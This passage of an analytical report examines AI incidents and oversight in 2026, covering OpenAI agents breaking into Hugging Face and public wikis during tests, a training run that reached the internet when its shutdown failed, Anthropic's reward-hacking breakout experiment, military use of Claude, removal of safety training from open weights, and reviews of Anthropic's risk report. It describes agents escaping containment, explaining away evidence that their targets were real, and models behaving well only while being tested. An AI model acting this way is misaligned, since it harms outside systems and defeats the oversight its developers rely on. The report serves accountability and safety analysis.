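OpenAI's account combines the two. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the break-in. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of them for probing the systems around them. Many already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read, in material about the public version of the test, that a correct answer might not be enough. OpenAI's version did not have that check, so continuing the attack did not help them.

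OpenAI also points out that it had turned off protections its customers' models have. In later tests, using the instructions and software from ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. This is reassuring about ChatGPT but less so about research, because a developer has to remove those protections to measure a model's full hacking ability, which leaves only the test environment to contain the model.

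In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the set-up was more at fault than the models' aims. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had added two alignment failures to that explanation: the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

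To test the link with training, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations that drew on the summer's incidents, that model tried to break out and attack other systems. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents, which Anthropic presents only as a hypothesis.

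The July post also expressed cautious optimism that newer models behave better. Of the three Claude models involved, the oldest carried on after recognising that its target was real, and only the newest stopped. But these were three models in three different exercises, as Anthropic acknowledged, and the UK institute's report on Mythos 5 came out five days after the post.

Willison (2026), who kept a running list of the cases on his blog, wrote that it was "entirely unsurprising" for agents with internet access and no cyber safeguards to attack real targets. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued that separate sandboxes may not be enough if agents can leave instructions for one another in something they share, as OpenAI's agents did. He compared this to a computer worm, because each agent could pass on the instructions that had taken it over. Under its new rules, OpenAI addresses part of this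 problem by isolating workloads more strictly and training models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

Others complained about how slowly the facts came out. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that details were arriving piecemeal, with a seven-point update from OpenAI and a full report from Hugging Face. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's cooperation but said that no company could solve AI safety by "working in secret". Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. That seems unlikely, because Hugging Face had contacted law enforcement before anyone knew the source, and OpenAI restricted access to the research model and put its largest planned training run on hold.

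### The September run

On 26 August OpenAI said it had built new network controls to prevent a single compromised system from giving a model internet access. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now required monitoring of their reasoning in all training and testing with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

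On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got onto the internet and reached a public chatbot service. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that controlled which addresses it could look up. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

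Detection within fifteen minutes was a great improvement on the spring, when agents had been getting online for weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening. The response was much less impressive. If the alarm counted as severe and reached someone immediately, the run lasted five times as long as the 30-minute rule allowed. If it didn't count as severe, the rule didn't cover the kind of event that had led OpenAI to write it.

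OpenAI had a safety case for the run, a written argument that it was safe enough to go ahead. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the safety case assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that "monitoring would detect attempts that succeeded". Only the second assumption was true, and detecting a breach does not contain it. The quoted assumptions did not include a working way to stop the run.

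The case also counts against the August claim about network controls, since one gap in a filter was apparently enough for a breach. OpenAI had said that some research systems still needed upgrades, so this run may not have had all the new protections. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements made after July had proved insufficient. Outsiders can't tell how often the automatic shutdown had worked before, because a successful shutdown would probably not make the news. Still, the shutdown failed in a real breach, so it needs more testing before anyone relies on it again.

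OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, testing and other tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further. In October its chief strategy officer said new monitoring would allow "immediate intervention" by staff. The officer gave no time limit that an outsider could check, although "immediate" sounds stricter than 30 minutes.

### From breach to disclosure

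The interval between a breach and its discovery ranged from minutes to months:

| Case | Breach | Discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI identified as source on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Irregular | April onwards | Anthropic's review, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Google, Irregular | May | Google learned in late July | 18 September, after press enquiries |
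| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | Its security team, 28 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | Automatic monitoring, in 15 minutes | By 26 September |

Most organisations told the public within about a week of learning about a breach, though Google took about seven weeks. The longest delays were between a breach and its discovery, generally in cases that nobody had been monitoring live.

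Outsiders also found breaches not in the table. In September, four researchers described how OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis while being trained to do web research. A week later, three of the researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its records and found edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries. The first test edits dated from mid-May.

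In July OpenAI had said it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face break-in. These finds don't necessarily contradict that statement, which covered only what OpenAI had found so far and only events as serious as the break-in. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean that little was left to find. The researchers could look because wikis keep a public history of every edit. Outsiders would find it much harder to detect similar activity on a private company's server, which has no such public record. As with the second rice variety in 2006, the number of known cases grew once people started looking.

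### What the law required

Of the two US states, only California had a relevant law in force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it would not cover a capable model trained with fewer. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

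Under this narrow definition, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A more relevant clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, but not hacking of OpenAI. Even so, getting past a barrier isn't necessarily deception. The Irregular cases fit the clause less well because there was no network barrier to get around.

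If the clause did apply to OpenAI, the deadline would depend on what counts as discovery. The fifteen days would end on 4 August if counted from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face, or on 12 July if counted from 27 June, when staff traced an alert to the test. By 12 July, OpenAI had not yet told anyone outside the company about a break-in. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so the public can't readily check whether a company filed one.

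New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to any of these cases.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". That duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking it until 2 August 2026. Serious incidents include serious harm to people's health or to property, and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed a voluntary code, which Meta refused to sign. The code asks developers to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, which for OpenAI would have meant by 25 July.

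It is uncertain whether the Act covered these tests. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and shared a message board with that model, was already a commercial product. A regulator could therefore have authority over one model but not the other.

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a special AI law. To prove deception, it would have to identify a claim that was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. A promise that a model cannot reach the internet would be much easier to challenge than a description of a test environment as "highly isolated". The agency could also argue that a developer's testing practices were unfair, but it would have to show substantial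 harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid. Such harm would be hard to show in Google's three cases if, as the company says, its model did no damage.

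## Limits on use after release: military customers and downloadable models

After the test breaches of 2026, developers could at least search their own logs. But once a developer gives a model to a military customer or publishes its weights, other people hold most of the records of how it is used.

### Two uses that Anthropic excluded

Anthropic let the US military use Claude for most purposes, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the company's chief executive named two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. He accepted partially autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use, and the two sides failed to agree.

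Outsiders could not easily tell which military uses Anthropic permitted. In an earlier help page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, Anthropic says it may relax its rules for selected government customers but will keep its bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 its terms for military users permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Someone who had read only the help page could have mistaken a permitted operation for a breach.

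The court issued that order in a lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the order describes what Anthropic could observe and control. The usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a deployed model. The version of Claude for national-security users had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The government and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it, without Anthropic's supervision.

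Anthropic had a reason to stress how little access it had, because the Pentagon had accused it of being able to sabotage its models. In April, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's argument to an appeals court that it had no "kill switch". But the government offered no evidence against Anthropic's account of its limited access. That account also weakens some of the company's own claims. In February, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said that, to the best of its knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected a single government mission, but a company that cannot see the prompts would not necessarily know whether they had.

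The appeals court in Washington described the limits differently. It voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic under another law, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon's Claude ban*. The court said that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The California order describes one such problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

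Both descriptions can be right. Training can make a model refuse certain requests, but a request to rank possible targets usually doesn't show whether a person will review the list. Compliance with a ban on fully autonomous weapons depends on what happens after the model answers, so the developer has to rely on the contract.

### Claude, Maven and the Minab school strike

Anthropic supplied Claude to many military users through Palantir, a software company that works for the Pentagon. According to Scientific American, Claude became available in late 2024 on a Palantir platform cleared for information up to "secret". Citing the BBC, 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that Claude was also part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, where it helped to sort and analyse intelligence.

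On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the military six months to phase them out. The next day the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and two American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

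In June, Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports both statements and adds that the Pentagon struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using a platform that ran Claude.

The two statements are compatible if a human approves every strike planned with Maven. But then Amodei's conclusion rests on how the military is supposed to use Maven, and he offered no evidence about how this target was chosen. Anthropic could not have checked whether Claude had summarised intelligence about the school, placed the school on a list, or processed nothing about it.

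The pace of the strikes does not show how carefully people reviewed each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which would have left a single reviewer almost no time to check anything. Twenty people working in parallel around the clock would have had about 29 minutes for each target. Planners may also have approved many of the targets before the war. All of these arrangements would keep a human in the loop and so comply with Anthropic's rule, but some would be much more dangerous than others.

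Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir supplies Maven, so it may be able to learn more than Anthropic could. But it was judging its own product, and outsiders have no records to check its claim against.

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were asking for the results. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Of these causes, Erfan's headline mentions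 only AI. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a later Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's document had been nearly finished for months and would be published after 3 November at the earliest. The Pentagon still had not released it by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

Even the full report might not answer the question Amodei faced. A finding that staff relied too much on AI would not show which program they had relied on, or whether Claude's output was wrong. The report could also show a disastrous use of Claude that the contract allowed.

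Anthropic could have asked its customers, but asking carried a risk. One of its executives had asked a Pentagon software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation that the California order does not identify. A Pentagon memorandum then cited the question as part of the company's "hostile posture". The order found no evidence showing what had worried the executive or that Anthropic had tried to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to it. Other suppliers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to ask.

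The Pentagon's decision to drop Claude also showed that Anthropic did not control the deployed copies, since it had no technical way to remove them itself or to confirm that the removal was complete. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected to finish moving the classified workloads within weeks. According to 정, the removal ran about two months late because Claude was built into so many systems. On 13 October, Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, quoted Palantir's technology chief as saying Claude had "already been replaced".

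This resembles the feed-only rule for StarLink, under which Aventis was responsible for grain it no longer held. But the Pentagon was a single known customer with its own records, so an auditor would at least know where to look.

### The LLaMA leak

A developer that publishes weights does not know who its users are. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models for non-commercial research, and gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later someone shared them as a torrent, which lets users copy files directly from each other's computers. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people who already had the files could keep sharing them.

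Meta's licence bound the researchers who had accepted it. People who downloaded the model by torrent had not accepted it, so Meta would have had to rely on copyright against them, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. The model ran equally well for both groups. A computer produces an answer by combining the user's text with the numbers in the file, and no step in that calculation checks for permission or needs a connection to Meta.

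Meta released the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023 for almost anyone to download, with a use policy that banned military applications. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, had built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. Reuters knew about the project because the researchers had described it in a paper. Without that paper, Meta would have had no routine way to find out about the project.

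Days later Meta announced that US national-security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The same file could now be permitted on one military computer and prohibited on another, so finding a copy would not be enough to show a breach.

### Licences without a military limit

Some developers have since dropped limits on use. Google's earlier Gemma models came with a list of prohibited uses, and Google reserved the right to restrict use of the models "remotely or otherwise". It could do that for a model on its own servers, but not for a copy on a laptop with no internet connection. In April 2026 it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows use for any purpose and grants "irrevocable" copyright permission.

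Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 under a modified MIT licence, another standard permissive licence. The main added condition requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. This is easier to check than a ban on military use, because a product that large is hard to hide and anyone can see whether it displays the name.

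Neither licence requires users to report what they do or gives the developer a way to monitor private copies. A military does not breach either licence merely by using the model. The developer therefore avoids making a promise it could not enforce, but the licences offer no protection to anyone worried about use by militaries.

### Open testing and irreversible release

The main safety argument for publishing weights is that outsiders can test the model. A researcher can run the same version thousands of times without the developer's permission, examine its internal calculations and let others repeat the work. With a hosted model, the developer can change the version, limit the number of tests or close the researcher's account. Open weights also help defenders, as Hugging Face found in July when commercial models would not analyse the break-in.

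The same access lets people change a model. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. The published model might therefore refuse a dangerous request in testing while a modified copy answers it. Outside testers can also study this by trying to remove the safeguards themselves, but they can't stop anyone else from removing them.

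A developer that learns of a serious danger can withdraw a hosted model. If it has published the weights, it can take down its own download page and ask users to delete their copies. Suppose 1,000 people have a copy, and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000, and a single surviving copy is enough to make more. Crews also failed to remove escaped bentgrass from Oregon's ditches, but each plant they killed left fewer to spread.

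Supporters of open weights reply that what matters is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other models or a search engine. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government watch for signs of danger. This was reasonable for models that added little to existing risks. But if the first clear sign of danger comes from a model that is already public, the government can use that evidence only in decisions about later releases.

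The two arguments partly concern different assurances. Outside testing can check a claim about what a model does, but not a claim about who has it or what they use it for. A developer could get much of the benefit by giving independent testers the weights before deciding whether to publish them. But the developer would choose the testers and could set their terms, whereas publication lets the developer's critics test the model too. If a model might give people a dangerous new ability, testing it privately first seems better, because the developer can still publish the weights later but cannot undo publication.

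### What could show a breach

| Evidence | Model supplied through a contractor | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | Prompts and risk scores may exist, but the developer may be unable to read them | Available if a hosting company runs the model; the developer has none for private copies |
| Customer audit | An auditor with security clearance could compare prompts with records of human approval | Possible for a known user, but there is no complete list of users |
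| Traces in outputs | Secrecy usually keeps them from outsiders | Characteristic answers or model names can identify the model behind a product |
| Whistleblowers | Staff could reveal a prohibited use, at legal risk to themselves | Staff could reveal a private copy that nobody outside knew about |

For Minab, an audit would be the most useful. The auditor would need any prompts about the site, Claude's answers, the name of the person who approved the target, and records of when that person opened the file and made the decision. To check the general claim that a human decides, the auditor could draw a random sample of strikes from the whole campaign. If all 300 strikes in a sample had a genuine human decision, it would be unlikely that more than 1% of all strikes lacked one. The sample would have to come from a complete list of strikes, and the auditor would need a definition of "genuine"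 that excluded hurried clicks.

Traces are more useful for commercial products. In March 2026 a user of the coding tool Cursor noticed an internal name that pointed to Moonshot's model Kimi K2.5, and Cursor confirmed that it had built its new model on Kimi. Moonshot then said that Cursor had access through an authorised partner. The trace correctly identified the model, but it couldn't show whether the use was allowed, which required the contract.

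The public has so far learned more from the officials who described the unreleased Minab review to Bloomberg than from any log or audit. Those officials had an investigation to describe because the Pentagon had opened one. If a group runs a downloaded model on its own machines and publishes nothing, there may be no investigation to leak, and a member may be the only person able to report what the group is doing.

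## Anthropic's 2026 risk report and the outside review of it

When Anthropic runs its models on its own computers, it has the kind of records it lacked when the Pentagon used Claude. In August 2026 it used such records to support a written assurance about how dangerous its models were. In October METR, one of the groups that had investigated OpenAI's July break-in, published a review that accepted the assurance but not most of the argument for it.

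### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had by 15 July. The most capable was Model 2, an unreleased model slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall. The report rates as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The new report raised the rating from "very low" to "low", according to a blog commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

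This assurance is about harm, so it is harder to refute than a promise that a model can't reach the internet. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe over six months is either 1% or 10%. Six months without a catastrophe would be 99% likely in the first case and 90% likely in the second, so they would barely help distinguish the two. Until a catastrophe happens, critics of the rating have to challenge the reasoning behind it.

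Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's report is at least structured. It divides the argument into eight claims that a reviewer can accept or reject individually.

### The eight claims

The last column of this table sorts the claims by what each seems to depend on most.

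| | Claim, in plain terms | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly | Limited capability |
| 2 | The misalignment Anthropic knows about is expected to do little harm | Training, and observed behaviour |
| 3 | Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely | Training, and tests of the result |
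| 4 | Hidden misalignment that appears only in some situations is expected to do little harm | Training, and tests of the result |
| 5 | If known or situation-specific misalignment did threaten a catastrophe, safeguards would probably prevent it | Monitoring and blocking |
| 6 | Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from the hidden misalignment in claim 3 | Monitoring and blocking |
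| 7 | Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could happen | Completeness of the analysis |
| 8 | There is little risk from someone making a model misaligned on purpose | Security |

Together, the claims are that the models probably couldn't cause a catastrophe unnoticed, probably wouldn't try, and would probably be stopped if they tried. The safeguards are least certain in claim 6, which covers the worst case, so for that case the argument depends on claims 1 and 3.

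Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training these models received, and an assessment of their behaviour. It says that each makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but that together they make it "very unlikely". This is reasonable if the four are independent. Four independent pieces of evidence that each cut the odds by a factor of three would together cut them by a factor of 81. If all four had the same weakness, the odds might fall by little more than a factor of three.

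The assessment and much of the experience with earlier models may well share a weakness, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, saying that models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes. It also acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks, and that capabilities and behaviour could change suddenly as models get larger. These last two limitations apply directly to claim 1.

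For claims 5 and 6, an appendix separates monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action. Reading a transcript the next day may be good enough when staff can still undo the damage. It doesn't help when the harm is irreversible, so the case for safety from such harm depends much more on blocking. The test environment is one of the blocking measures, and three weeks before publishing the report, Anthropic discovered that some of its supposedly offline tests were connected to the internet.

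### What METR accepted and what it didn't

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

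This last criticism is about sensitivity, the problem that troubled the maize laboratories. Suppose a developer's methods rate the risk "low" 95% of the time when it is low and 60% of the time when it is higher. Someone who started out thinking the two cases equally likely should be only 61% sure that the risk is low after reading that rating, so the report would be weak evidence even if the developer were completely honest.

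There are other reasons to doubt the sensitivity of Anthropic's checks. According to the blog commentary, Anthropic downgraded an earlier rating on chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in one of its automatic filters, which it had not noticed at the time. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses a case in which unrestricted agents worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and how far Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to grading in training. Such grading could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would then be less likely to notice a problem.

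Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of the report. They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but they did not check the underlying transcripts to see whether Anthropic had described that evidence correctly.

### An assurance that gets weaker as models improve

An argument from limited capability is valid, because a model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its aims are. But developers are working hard to make their models more capable, so this is the support most likely to disappear.

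A simplified version of the argument multiplies three probabilities:

Risk = P(misaligned) × P(capable, if misaligned) × P(safeguards fail, if both)

Suppose these are 10%, 1% and 50%, which gives a risk of 0.05%. If the next model is much more capable and the middle figure rises to 50%, the risk rises fiftyfold to 2.5%, even though Anthropic's training and monitoring are as good as before. If there were strong evidence that the chance of misalignment was only 0.1%, the risk from the more capable model would still be only 0.025%. These invented figures show why METR's reasons matter more than its agreement. Someone who read only that METR agreed might expect the rating to hold for the next model.

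METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on models automating research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of newer evidence that the model could not do such research, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field.

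Six months later, this kind of evidence was getting weaker. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The blog commentary notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to measure further improvement. Skill at AI research is different from skill at covert sabotage, but METR's October agreement depended on the same models being limited, and the tests that could show those limits were becoming less useful.

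### What the public version left out

The internal report METR read contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The public can read the eight claims, look for gaps between them, and compare METR's objections with the limitations Anthropic admits. But without seeing the examples, readers cannot tell whether METR drew the right lesson from them. The examples might show a monitor missing something trivial or something serious. Outsiders also cannot run Model 2, the most capable system the report covers.

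Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a description of what a monitor failed to catch could help someone evade it. Still, the omission made the monitoring look better than METR thought it was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another difference that made the public report more reassuring than the private one. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public sentence was probably true, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to two or how unsure Anthropic was.

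Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but did not change its conclusions. This reflects well on Anthropic's handling of the review, but a right of veto is still a problem for readers, because they see only the reviews that a developer has allowed to be published.

Greater access can also come with greater secrecy. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR had much fuller access and could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so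 another expert might have read it differently.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October, five days before METR's review came out, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR had done the review under the older terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with four organisations.

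| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models, using internal tools | Its results, without a veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Its findings, subject to redaction and requests for delay |
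| Transluce, at OpenAI | Selected alignment tests and a handful of models | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings as the work progresses, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may say whether these affected its conclusions. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

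The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but the public will learn nothing specific about it. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's most capable model in July was also internal. Developers can use such models for months before releasing them, so a report limited to released models may omit the ones that matter most.

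Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal. This right is useful because readers who learn of a refusal on an important point know where to be suspicious, though they don't learn what Apollo was told.

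In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, since nobody had forced OpenAI to make them, but thought they clearly fell short of Altman's promise, and on the published terms he is right.

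### Secrecy and independence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It says the November redactions removed information that could accelerate other developers. Such redactions have a safety rationale as well as a commercial one, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could bring forward the danger that METR was assessing. But the evidence becomes more sensitive as the risk rises, so the public may see less of it as it becomes more important.

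Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic could not silence the evaluators. Anthropic can't stop them from publishing a conclusion, but if they publish it without the evidence, readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement only if METR is competent and independent.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

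The social ties are a fair reason for suspicion, but an evaluator protecting a friend would probably not have made the criticisms METR made in May and October. A sceptic could answer that METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion each time. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot make them leave. The closest thing to an internal authority was Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. It could have requested an external review of the report but had not, according to Mowshowitz's commentary.

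Funding raises a similar problem. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has other resources and raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but its team at Anthropic relies on the company for equipment and entry. Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

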